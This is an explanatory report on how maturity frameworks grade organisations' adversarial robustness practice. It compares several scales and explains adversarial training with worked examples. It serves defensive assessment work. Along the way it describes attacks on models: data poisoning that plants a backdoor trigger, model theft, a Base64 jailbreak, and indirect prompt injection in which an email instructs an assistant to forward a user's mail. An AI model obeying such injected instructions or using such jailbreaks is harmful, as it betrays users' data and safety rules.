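# Assessing the maturity of adversarial robustness practice in AI development

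## Adversarial attacks and what a maturity framework grades

An adversarial attack is an input, or a change to training data, designed to make a machine-learning model fail. Adversarial robustness is how well the model keeps behaving as intended under such an attack. A maturity framework describes stages of practice against which an assessor grades an organisation, and a few now cover the protection of AI models. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) has three grades for model robustness: "not implemented" if developers ignore adversarial attacks when they build models, "partially implemented" if they train security-critical models (those whose failure under attack would do serious harm) against a pre-defined set of attacks, and "fully implemented" if they train all models against potential attacks.

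Engineers also use "robustness" when there is no attacker. For example, a diagnostic model may do worse on new images after a hospital upgrades its X-ray machine, and resistance to that kind of change is non-adversarial robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, show that Article 15 of the Act reserves "robustness" for accidental disturbances and puts deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity". So an assessor who asks a company for its robustness results may get extensive documentation on sensor noise but nothing about attackers.

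### How people attack models

Much of the research began with altered inputs to classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In one experiment, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a model misread them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terms and attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe how attackers find such alterations. An attacker with full access to the model uses optimisation to look for the smallest change to the input that makes the model choose the wrong category. The model's gradients, which give the effect of each small change in the input on the output, guide the search. An attacker without that access can send altered inputs and observe the answers, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 tries. Real attackers may use simpler methods. When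 researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They seeded the training data with documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. The models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training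 text. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor like this because the testers don't know the trigger. Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter.

An attacker who can only query a model can still steal it by sending many queries, recording the answers and training a copy on them, as researchers first did with several commercial online services. The original keeps working, so theft doesn't fit the definition of an adversarial attack well. It belongs here because the thief can use the copy to work out altered inputs, with full access and no one watching, and then try them on the original. The usual countermeasures, such as limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones, are applied in the system around the model rather than in its training.

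Language models are open to two further attacks. One is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules. For example, a user might write a forbidden request in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. The model has learnt Base64 from its general training data, but its safety training may have included few requests in that form, so it may decode the request and answer it.

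The victim of prompt injection is usually the user. Someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. For example, if an assistant handles a person's email, a stranger can send a message telling it to forward certain emails to the stranger's address. The assistant may comply because its instructions and the material it reads both arrive as text through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, and use "prompt injection" more broadly to include instructions that the user types in. Readers comparing company reports should check which sense each report uses.

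### Stating the attack and counting its successes

A model can hold up well against one of these attacks and fail against another. A claim of robustness therefore means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Souly and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who can change a fixed number of training examples in any way, and who wants the backdoor to work reliably when the trigger appears without changing the model's behaviour when it does not.

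The most disputed part of a threat model is how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and any defences. A black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. For the UK government, Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed work published up to the end of 2023 (*Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*). They found white-box attacks in 60% of the academic research on attacks, and they consider such threat models unrealistic. Vassilev and colleagues support using them because they test a defence against the worst attacker it could meet. A company that tests only against black-box attackers is relying on its model staying secret, so the worst case seems the safer default for an assessor, at least when the model's parameters are public or easy to copy.

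Two figures summarise the results of a test under a given threat model. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under a stated attack. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

Testers give 1,000 photographs to a hypothetical model that reads road signs. With no attack, the model reads 900 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The testers then attack those 900 photographs, with a limit on how far they may change each pixel, and the model misreads 360. It still reads 540 of the original 1,000 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 54%. The attack's success rate is 40%, because it worked on 360 of the 900 photographs.

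The two figures do not add up to 100% because the 100 photographs that the model misread from the start lower robust accuracy but are left out of the attack's success rate. The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose the attacker needs the model to mistake the sign for a speed limit, and that this happened in 90 of the 360 misreadings. The success rate is then 90 in 900, or 10%, while robust accuracy remains 54%, even though the model, photographs and alterations are the same. A company could truthfully report either success rate, and a reader would need the threat model to know which one it was.

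Free text often has no single right answer, so testers of language models rely mostly on the attack success rate, and they have to decide what counts as a success. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They defined the success rate as the percentage of triggered outputs that switched language, and clean accuracy as the percentage of untriggered outputs that did not. For the gibberish attack, they measured perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and took a rise of more than 50 as a sign of success. A different threshold could give a different result. It also helps to know how an attack affected the model's ordinary performance, so *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) has entries for performance on the original task before and after poisoning, as well as for the success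 rate.

The defence in the Breier grades is adversarial training, training a model on attacks generated against it, paired with the correct answers, so that it learns to resist them. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues count it among the strongest and most widespread defences, though they found no evaluation of it outside the laboratory.

### Where maturity frameworks come from

Maturity frameworks are older than the study of attacks on neural networks. They began when the US federal government wanted a way to judge the companies that wrote its software. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University started work on a framework in November 1986 and released a short description and a questionnaire in September 1987. These grew into the Capability Maturity Model for software. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) describes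 five levels: initial, repeatable, defined, managed and optimizing. At the lowest level, staff improvise and success depends on particular people. At higher levels, the organisation has a process that its staff follow, then measures it, then uses the measurements to improve it.

Some trained teams used the model to help an organisation find its own weak points, and others used it to help a buyer choose between contractors. A firm has reason to be frank when it wants to improve, but it has reason to look good when it wants a contract. The institute had meant the questionnaire as a simple tool for finding problems, but Paulk and colleagues complain that people too often mistook it for the model itself. Security checklists that firms fill in for customers are often misused in a similar way.

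Software security adopted maturity models around 2008 and 2009. Two of its best-known are the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) and the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM). Both descend from Pravir Chandra's OpenSAMM, according to OWASP SAMM, the volunteer project that maintains SAMM. They have since become different kinds of tools.

SAMM prescribes what an organisation should do to reach the next level. Each security practice starts at an implicit level 0, where nothing is done, and rises through ad hoc effort to mastery at scale at level 3. An organisation chooses its own target for each practice, which need not be level 3. BSIMM describes what organisations already do, without judging whether they should do it. OWASP SAMM's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) compared to Software Assurance Maturity Model* explains that BSIMM's levels reflect how common an activity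 is, so few organisations carry out a given level 3 activity. SAFECode, an industry group that publishes guidance on secure software, adds that BSIMM does not assess which practices work better.

If hardly any firm trains its AI models against attacks, a firm that does nothing will look average under a descriptive maturity model but rank at the bottom under a prescriptive one. But a prescriptive model depends on its authors' judgement of what works, and in this field such judgements have often been wrong.

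### Graded practice and measured robustness

Both kinds of maturity model grade what an organisation does, not how its machine learning models behave in a robustness test. *MLSMM* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2023), a draft framework that adapts SAMM to machine learning, places an organisation at level 1 for "model hardening" when it uses measures such as adversarial training ad hoc, level 2 when hardening is standard for every model, and level 3 when hardening is part of training by design. None of these levels requires the hardened models to withstand any specified attack.

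Suppose a firm trained its road-sign model against one attack, small changes to pixels. The model is security-critical and the firm fixed its list of attacks in advance, even though the list has only one entry, so an assessor could reasonably award "partially implemented". The model's robust accuracy is 54% under that attack, but drops to 15% when a tester tries stickers. The grade stays the same because the firm's practice has not changed. A second firm has never thought about attacks, but it built its model on one that a supplier had already hardened. That model scores 60% under the sticker attack, yet the firm's grade is "not implemented". These figures are invented, but the wording of the grades allows such results.

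Paulk and colleagues, who designed the first maturity model, knew about cases like the second firm. They accept that undisciplined organisations sometimes produce excellent software, generally through the heroic efforts of a dedicated team, but argue that such success gives no assurance about the next project, when the team may have left. The argument applies fairly well here. The second firm's good result lasts until it changes supplier. A test result covers one model under one attack at one moment, while a firm's habit of training models against attacks carries over to its future models.

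Grading practice makes sense if good practice usually leads to good results, but for adversarial robustness that link is weaker than one would like. Vassilev and colleagues describe how one team of researchers got past 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence they face. A firm that had faithfully adopted one of those defences would have lacked much of the protection it was meant to provide.

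Breier and colleagues recognize the gap in general terms, citing an older checklist for security controls that distinguishes whether a control is present from whether it is effective. But their robustness grades do not specify which of the two an assessor should check. "Trained to be robust" can mean that the training took place or that it worked. An assessor can award the grade from training records alone under the first reading but needs test results under the second, and the rubric sets no minimum robust accuracy.

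## Choosing a grading scale

At least four published scales grade adversarial robustness directly, and the same firm can score in the middle of one and at the bottom of another. Breier and colleagues grade a firm on which models it has trained against attacks and which attacks it chose. MLSMM, the draft framework by Jedrzejewski and colleagues, grades how regularly a firm hardens its models. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) measures how far a firm has rolled out its protective measures. *AI Maintenance* (Chen and Das, 2023) grades a single model by the kinds of trouble it can withstand. Since August 2025, several bodies have also published frameworks for a company's whole AI security programme, in which robustness is a small item.

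### Two changes in one step

Model robustness is one of 31 controls, or "evaluation factors", that an assessor grades under the framework of Breier and colleagues. Each factor has three grades. For backups, a firm gets the middle grade if it has procedures for its critical information systems, and the top grade if it has formal procedures for all of them. To move up, the firm mainly extends much the same kind of backup to more systems.

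To move from "partially implemented" to "fully implemented" on model robustness, a firm must cover all its models instead of only the security-critical ones, and train them against "potential" attacks instead of a pre-defined set. A firm can make either change without the other, but the rubric has no grade for a firm that has made only one.

| | Fixed set of attacks | Wide range of potential attacks |
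|---|---|---|
| Security-critical models only | Partially implemented | No grade |
| All models | No grade | Fully implemented |

Suppose a retailer trains every model it builds, including one that predicts umbrella demand, against the same three attacks and no others. A hospital group trains its two diagnostic models against every attack its testers could devise, but does not train its canteen forecasting models this way. Neither organization meets the wording of the top grade, and the middle grade understates what each has done. The hospital group may well be the safer of the two, since few attackers would gain anything by fooling a canteen forecast.

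Breier and colleagues let assessors turn each grade into an implementation score anywhere from 0 to 1, with the three grades only as a guideline. If the grades stand for 0, 0.5 and 1, which is the natural reading, the retailer and the hospital group could both get 0.75. But someone who saw only the scores would not know that one firm needs to deal with more attacks and the other with more models. It seems better to record the firm's place in the table first and choose a number afterwards.

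The assessor also has to decide which attacks count as "potential". Requiring each model to resist the attacks that its threat model lists as plausible is more workable than requiring it to resist every attack in the same paper's classification. That classification includes model theft, inputs that exhaust a system's computing resources, and hardware faults that an attacker induces. Training a model on altered inputs doesn't protect against hardware faults, so if every attack counted, no firm could earn the top grade through training.

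Under that reading, the firm sets its own pass mark because it writes its own threat model, and a short threat model makes the top grade easier to reach. The two columns of the table also become harder to tell apart, because a list taken from a threat model is itself a pre-defined set. They then differ only in how the firm drew up the list. It may have worked out what an attacker would try against each model, or used whichever attacks came with its software.

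The lower grades also leave gaps. "Not implemented" describes a firm that ignores attacks when it builds its models. A firm that has studied the attacks and decided to limit queries instead of retraining doesn't fit that description, but it doesn't qualify for the middle grade either. Read strictly, the middle grade also excludes a firm that has trained only three of its four security-critical models. If all of a firm's models are security-critical, the two rows of the table merge and the grade depends only on the attacks.

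### Regularity, roll-out and kinds of risk

MLSMM has no equivalent of the columns in that table. Jedrzejewski and colleagues divide machine-learning development into nine phases, from setting requirements to monitoring, and attach 19 security practices from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures. Model hardening belongs to the training phase, and its levels are ad hoc (1), standard for every model (2) and by design (3). At level 3, the firm does not harden models only in reaction to events.

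A firm that trains every model against one weak attack could reach level 3 if the training is part of its normal process. It might not even need adversarial training, because hardening also includes network distillation, in which developers train a second network on the outputs of a first. The top two levels are hard to tell apart too. If a firm already hardens every model routinely, it is unclear what records would show that it does so "by design".

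The same draft has a separate practice for ensembles, which are groups of models that produce an answer together. A firm reaches level 2 when it adds or removes ensembles in response to specific threats, and level 3 when it keeps shuffling them so that attackers learn less. Similar wording would have improved the hardening levels. MLSMM was an early proposal that left the full questionnaire and trials with companies to future work, so an assessor who adopts it has to supply many of the questions.

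Reuel and colleagues, a team from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, designed their scale for a survey of 1,000 large organisations about responsible AI in general. One item is "measures to prevent adversarial attacks", and a respondent picks one of five answers:

1. The firm does not apply such measures.
2. It is assessing them but has not used them yet.
3. It has used them ad hoc.
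4. It has defined requirements and is rolling them out for all its relevant models.
5. It requires them for all its relevant models, which the survey calls "fully operationalized".

Of the scale's five answers, only the fifth earns 100 points and the rest earn 0, so a firm halfway through a roll-out gets the same score as one that has done nothing. A firm's overall score is the average across all the measures that apply to it. A company that used every measure ad hoc would therefore score 0 and fall into the lowest level, which would wrongly describe it as not mitigating the risks it has identified. In a survey, strict scoring may be a sensible guard against executives who answer generously, but someone assessing a single firm would do better to keep the five answers and ignore the points.

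The item's wording is loose in three places. "Measures" could mean either adversarial training or a limit on queries. Respondents decide for themselves which models are "relevant". The top answer describes a requirement, which a firm can have even if some teams don't meet it.

The survey also splits adversarial robustness across risk categories. It lists red teaming, in which testers attack a system to try to make it fail, under reliability, and adversarial testing under cybersecurity. Respondents answered only about measures for risks they had marked as relevant, so a firm that had never considered reliability would have lost no points for ignoring attacks.

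Chen and Das, of IBM Research, grade models rather than firms. They copied the idea of six levels from the scale for self-driving cars:

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond what ordinary training gives it |
| 1 | Cope with natural changes in its inputs, such as road signs against a different sky |
| 2 | Withstand the worst case of one risk, for example adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool it) |
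| 3 | Withstand several selected risks |
| 4 | Withstand all known risks together |
| 5 | Match human values and user feedback as well, and add new protections automatically |

This is the only one of the four scales on which a grade clearly depends on how a model behaves. For level 1, a tester can run the model on a fixed set of representative data. From level 2 upwards, the tester has to search for inputs that make the model fail. Chen and Das compare the testing to a car inspection and expect owners to repeat it, because a model can break again after it has been fixed. They also suggest that regulators or the setting might require higher levels before a model is deployed for high-risk uses.

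But the levels give little information about how well a model resists attackers in particular. Adversarial examples count as a single risk, so a model can be at level 2 whether it withstands one way of altering images or twenty. It could then rise to level 3 by learning to cope with blurred or noisy images, without resisting any further attack. The levels therefore mix accidental and deliberate disturbances, which the EU's AI Act keeps apart. Level 4 covers all *known* risks, so a model could lose that level as soon as someone publishes a new attack.

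The scale has no pass mark, so the assessor has to decide whether a robust accuracy of 40%, for example, counts as withstanding an attack. The assessor also has to decide whether the levels are cumulative, which is unclear. A model that resists altered pixels but fails when the sky changes colour meets the description of level 2 but not level 1. Since the higher levels are supposed to cover more risks, it is more cautious to test for both levels before awarding level 2.

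### One firm on all four scales

A hypothetical firm has 20 image-recognition models, 4 of which are security-critical. An engineer took the initiative to train those 4 against a fixed set of image-altering attacks, though the firm has no policy on the subject. The 4 models have since withstood attacks by testers. The other 16 have had only ordinary training.

This firm fits the "partially implemented" grade in Breier and colleagues' rubric exactly. On MLSMM it is at level 1, because the hardening was ad hoc. In the survey by Reuel and colleagues, it would give the third of the five answers, which is worth 0 points. Chen and Das's scale grades each of the firm's 20 models instead of the firm, with the four hardened models at level 2 and the rest at level 0. Averaging these grades would give 0.4, which doesn't describe any of the models.

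So the same work earns a middle grade, the lowest positive level or nothing, depending on the scale. The scales differ further once the firm decides to improve. Suppose it can afford only one of two plans. Under the first, it makes a policy of training all 20 models against the existing set of attacks. Under the second, the engineer keeps working informally on the same four models but trains them against a much wider range of attacks. Suppose also that tests would confirm the results of either plan.

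| Scale | Now | All 20 models, same attacks, by policy | Same 4 models, many more attacks, ad hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breier and colleagues | Partially implemented | No exact grade | No exact grade |
| Jedrzejewski and colleagues | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| Reuel and colleagues | Answer 3, 0 points | Answer 5, 100 points | Answer 3, 0 points |
| Chen and Das | 4 models at level 2, 16 at level 0 | 20 models at level 2 | 4 models at level 2 or 3, 16 at level 0 |

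In the last cell, the four models reach level 3 if the new attacks include another kind of risk, such as a backdoor planted in the training data. If the engineer only adds more ways of altering images, the models stay at level 2.

A manager with a target on MLSMM or on the survey score would always choose the first plan, but it might be the wrong choice. If attackers care only about the four critical models, the firm would spend money on 16 models that nobody wants to attack and leave the four exposed to any attack outside the fixed set. In that case, the second plan would protect the firm better but would not raise its rating on either scale.

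The firm could also raise its survey score with less effort, by writing a one-sentence policy stating that its security-critical models are the "relevant" ones and that each must have adversarial training. The score would then rise from 0 to 100 without any change to a model, while the other three grades would stay the same. The policy would have some value, since the next critical model would get the same training even if the engineer left, but too little to justify a 100-point rise.

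### Scales for a whole security programme

Most companies that look for a maturity model today will first find a broader kind. The security vendor Cycode, in *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)*, counts five released by independent bodies between August 2025 and June 2026, and notes that each addresses a different question. Four come from organisations that security teams already know: two from OWASP, and one each from the SANS Institute and the Cloud Security Alliance.

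SANS, which trains security staff, published its model in May 2026. Cochran (2026), in *AI Security Maturity Model eBook*, describes five stages, from "Unaware/Ad Hoc" to "Optimizing/Adaptive", and three pillars. "Protect" is about securing the firm's AI systems, "Utilize" about using AI for security work, and "Govern" about policy and oversight. The questionnaire that goes with it, SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), has 15 questions, and a firm gives itself 0 to 5 on each. One of them concerns adversarial testing:

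| Score | Adversarial testing at the firm |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | No tests specific to AI |
| 2 | Ordinary penetration tests include AI systems, but not in depth |
| 3 | Basic simulated attacks, with defences matched to techniques in MITRE ATLAS |
| 4 | A dedicated AI red team, automated attacks as part of the software release process, and coverage of every stage of an attack in ATLAS |
| 5 | Continuous testing, and automatic detection of new techniques |

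These scores depend on how thoroughly a firm tests, not on what the tests find, so a firm whose red team broke every model every month could still score a 4. The table also omits adversarial training, as does the neighbouring question on secure development, which lists threat modelling, validation of training data, guardrails and the detection of prompt injection.

The 20-model firm would probably get a 2 or a 3 for testing. Its testers simulated attacks, but for a 3 they would also have to match the firm's defences to ATLAS and document their work, because the SANS Institute tells firms to give themselves at most a 2 for anything they cannot document.

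The overall stage is a very weak measure of robustness. Under Cochran's default weights, Protect makes up 35% of the total. It has five questions, so if they count equally, the one on adversarial testing is worth 7%. A firm that went from no testing to the best testing described would gain 0.35 of a point on a five-point scale. Even that gain may not show, because a firm's overall stage cannot be more than one above its Govern stage or its weakest pillar. Cochran sets these caps so that strength in one area does not mask a serious weakness in another, which is sensible when grading a whole programme. But anyone who wants to know about robustness should ask for the firm's answer to the testing question instead of relying on its overall stage.

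The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released its *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) in the same month. It has five levels and twelve categories. Level 1 represents a firm with no AI-specific security and has no objectives. From level 2 up, each category has one to three objectives per level. According to the model, meeting an objective suggests, but doesn't prove, that a firm is at or near that level, and a firm may substitute its own objective if it is equally representative. The category closest to robustness is Model Security, which covers how a firm selects and approves models, fixes their versions, checks their integrity and origin, and monitors their behaviour. That description doesn't mention training or testing a model against attacks. Related defences appear in other categories: guardrails and input checks under Application Security, detection of poisoned data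 under Data Security, and plans for dealing with prompt injection under Incident Response.

The Cloud Security Alliance says its AI Security Maturity Model grades a security programme and cannot show whether a particular AI project is secure. It has a separate catalogue for assessing projects, the AI Controls Matrix. The alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* direct auditors to verify that a provider has assessed robustness and adversarial threats, and to check whether its red teaming is a formal procedure. Mogull (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, reports over 600 public comments on the maturity model's general structure, but the public had not yet reviewed its objectives, which were fairly new when it came out.

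The robustness scales could usefully borrow the alliance's practice of labelling each objective with the kind of deployment it applies to: a model that the firm runs on its own infrastructure, one that it uses through a cloud platform, or one that it reaches through a provider's interface or as part of another product. In the last case, the firm usually cannot retrain the model. Under Breier and colleagues' rubric, such a firm can only be rated "not implemented", however carefully it tests what it buys, unless its supplier's training counts. The assessor may drop a factor that doesn't apply, if the reasons are recorded, but the assessment then leaves out robustness for a firm that may be just as exposed to attacks as any other.

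OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA), from August 2025, adapts SAMM, the software security model that MLSMM also draws on. Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* lists eight domains, including privacy, design and operations, with three levels, from ad hoc awareness to fully integrated and continuously improved processes. Security testing is part of the Verification domain, along with tests against requirements and architecture reviews.

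The scoring is stricter than an average. According to SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI*, assessors work through yes-or-no questions, and an organisation reaches a level only if every answer up to that point is yes. If it also meets some of the criteria for the next level, it gets a plus sign, as in "1+". This is more accurate than rounding up or down. It would suit the retailer and the hospital group, which are both somewhere above "partially implemented", though it would not distinguish between them.

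OWASP took a different approach to that problem in June 2026, in a framework for companies that use AI agents. Its 45-cell grid crosses nine tiers of what a company runs with five levels of how well the company governs it. Cycode notes that in a few of the combinations, OWASP advises against deployment if governance is below level 3. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, the advice at the launch was to find the most advanced agents in use, start with the riskiest workloads, then invest in controls or restrict deployment. Forty-five cells may be more than most firms can fill in, but a grid keeps two different facts separate. The four-cell table for the Breier grades also does this, and is small enough for anyone to manage.

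### Which scale for which purpose

The rubric of Breier and colleagues is probably the best starting point for a first audit of a firm that trains its own models, provided that the assessor also uses the table. The assessor lists the models, marks those whose failure would do serious harm, and asks for the training records and the attacks used. Even if the firm falls into a cell without a grade, the assessor has learnt what is missing. MLSMM is less convenient here because it lacks finished questions, and a survey answer would not give the assessor a list of models.

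A firm that only buys models should begin with the SANS questions, because it can test a model even if it cannot retrain it. One question covers AI features sold by vendors, and a firm can score 3 on it only if it requires adversarial testing results from the vendor before buying.

Comparing firms is harder, because most of the scales let each firm define its own terms. Two companies can both be "partially implemented" even if one has called half its models security-critical and the other only one. An assessor can compare a firm's answer to the survey item from Reuel and colleagues with the answers of 1,000 organisations, at least if the firm has annual revenue of $500 million or more, as all those surveyed did. But the word "relevant" in that item is as open to interpretation as "security-critical", so the assessor should ask how many models it covers.

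The SANS Institute considers a 30-person company with good evidence that it is at stage 2 more secure than a large enterprise that claims stage 3 but cannot prove it. A buyer choosing between two suppliers would do better to specify the models and attacks itself and ask both for results under the same conditions than to rely on any of the scales.

MLSMM makes the most sense as a roadmap, because each of its levels is a step that a manager can plan. Jedrzejewski and colleagues expect each organisation to choose its own target for each practice. But the firm needs to add a list of attacks for each step, or it may regularly train against the wrong ones. If the plan covers all of AI security, the Cloud Security Alliance's model is the more natural choice. The Alliance suggests starting with a self-assessment of about 30 minutes across the twelve categories, then setting a target level, not necessarily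 the highest, and a date for each.

Only Chen and Das's scale is directly useful for judging a single model, and the level needs to be reported with the type of attack and the robust accuracy. For the road-sign model described earlier, a report might read "level 2, for changes to pixels within a stated limit, with a robust accuracy of 54%". A buyer who saw just "level 2" would not know that the same model gets only 15% right when someone puts stickers on the sign.

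## Training a model against a predefined set of attacks

At the middle grade of Breier and colleagues' rubric, the firm chooses which attacks to train against. A firm does best to write its threat model first and then look for attacks that fit it, because otherwise it may train its models to resist attacks nobody would try.

### Choosing the attacks

Google DeepMind has published a threat model for its Gemini models that other firms could imitate. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes an assistant that reads and sends email for its user. The attacker wants the assistant to send out a private detail, such as a passport number. The attacker can write an email that the assistant will read, but can't change the user's request. The attacker may guess that the user often asks for a summary of new mail, but doesn't know the passport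 number. Some tests assume a black-box attacker, who sees only the model's answers, and others assume one who also sees the model's output probabilities.

An attack succeeds only if the assistant calls the function that sends email, with the attacker's address and the correct private detail. Writing out the call as text doesn't qualify, because nothing has left the user's account. This definition is exact enough for a program to count the successes, which helps when there are thousands of attempts.

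Once a firm knows what its attackers want and can do, it can look for matching attacks in a public catalogue. MITRE ATLAS lists attack techniques, and Vassilev and colleagues' guide for NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. The AI Exchange, a free guide from OWASP, separates threats during development from threats through use of the model and threats to the running system. Readers answer risk questions to find the attacks that apply to them, then follow links to the controls for each. Adversarial training is only one of these controls, so threats it can't address, such as theft of the model from a server, belong in the firm's security plan but not in its attack set.

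To train a model against the types of attack in a catalogue, engineers need a collection of specific attacks or software that generates them. Public benchmarks are one source. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including AdvGLUE, which alters the text of language-comprehension tasks while keeping its meaning, and JailbreakV, a set of jailbreaks for models that take both images and text. But researchers chose these attacks for their own purposes, so training an email assistant on public jailbreaks may do little to prepare it for instructions hidden in emails. Developers also can't fairly test a model on the same examples they used to train it.

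### Finding the worst input and training on it

For classifiers, the standard training method comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For a training set of $n$ examples, its aim is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in S}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

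- $x_i$ is one of the $n$ inputs in the training data, such as a photograph of a road sign, and $y_i$ is its correct category.
- $\delta_i$ is the change that the attacker makes to that input, and $S$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows. For example, it might allow the attacker to move each pixel value, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most 8.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.
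- $L$ is the loss, a number that gets larger as the model's answer gets worse.
- $\max_{\delta_i\in S}$ means that the attacker picks the allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible.
- $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}$ adds up the losses for all $n$ inputs and divides by $n$, which gives the average.
- $\min_{\theta}$ means that the developer picks the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

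Ordinary training has the same aim without the attacker: it minimises the average loss on unaltered inputs.

One can work through both halves of the formula by hand if the classifier is small enough. For example, a linear classifier with three features and the weights (1, −2, 0.5) multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get a score. It outputs "stop sign" if the score is positive and "other" if it is negative. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.1.

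To lower the score, the attacker reduces the first feature by 0.1, which takes 0.1 off the score. The second weight is negative, so the attacker raises the second feature by 0.1, which takes off another 0.2. Reducing the third feature by 0.1 takes off 0.05. The total drop is 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.35, which is the largest drop any allowed change can cause.

A stop sign with the features (0.6, 0.3, 0.6) scores 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.3. This distance from zero is its margin. The attacker can change the features to (0.5, 0.4, 0.5), which score −0.05, so the classifier gets the sign wrong. Another stop sign, (0.8, 0.3, 0.6), has a margin of 0.5. An attacker who keeps to the limit can lower its score only to 0.15, so the classifier still gets it right.

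The developer then updates the weights using the perceptron rule, which changes nothing when the classifier gets an input right. When the classifier gives a negative score to an input that should have a positive one, the rule adds a small fraction of that input to the weights. Ordinary training would learn nothing from (0.6, 0.3, 0.6), which the classifier already gets right. Adversarial training instead uses the altered version, (0.5, 0.4, 0.5), which the classifier gets wrong. Adding a tenth of it gives the weights (1.05, −1.96, 0.55). The original input now scores 0.372, and the attacker can lower that by at most 0.1 × 3.56 = 0.356. The score would still be at least 0.016, so the input is now safe by a small margin. A real training run makes many thousands of these updates, and an update that protects a stop sign may expose some other sign.

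In a linear classifier, the signs of the weights give the worst change directly. In a neural network, the developer has to search for it. Mądry and colleagues search by projected gradient descent, and their training loop works like this:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the input.
2. Use the model's gradients to move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
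3. If a pixel has moved too far from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered input, paired with its correct category, and go on to the next inputs.

The search may miss the worst input, in which case low training loss does not guarantee robustness. To see how likely this was, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses. The researchers concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better, though they could not rule out a few isolated inputs with far higher loss.

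Adversarial training can also fail in ways that a record of "adversarial training: yes" would not show. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against an attack that took one large step instead of many small ones, the networks trained at the larger perturbation limits learnt to resist the single-step attack but had no robustness to the multi-step attack. Some small networks trained against the multi-step attack put every image in the same category. An assessor can catch both problems by asking how many steps the training attack used and how accurate the model is on unmodified images.

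### What image classifiers gain

Mądry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their best network correctly classified 87.3% of the unaltered photographs, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8. That was a notable result in 2017, but others have since done much better.

Researchers usually compare such networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for the same limit of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness*, from the benchmark-results site CodeSOTA, gives robust accuracies of 71.1% and 70.7% for two of the strongest. It leaves out a deeper network by Bartoldson and colleagues that ranked first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) appeared in June, so the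 record must be somewhat higher than 71.1%.

CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Attacks* reports that AutoAttack has a 100% success rate against an undefended network and about 29% against the two adversarially trained networks. Within this limit, adversarial training therefore raises robust accuracy from zero to about 71%. The site calculates the 29% by subtracting robust accuracy from 100%, so unlike a true attack success rate, it includes photographs that the networks would have misclassified without any attack.

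These gains depend heavily on how much the attacker may change. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives results for a smaller network, trained with projected gradient descent:

| Largest change to a pixel value | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.0% |
| 12/255 | 33.3% |
| 16/255 | 22.3% |
| 32/255 | 11.5% |

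Since there are ten categories, random guessing would get about 10% right, so at the largest limit the training achieved almost nothing.

### Training language models on attacks

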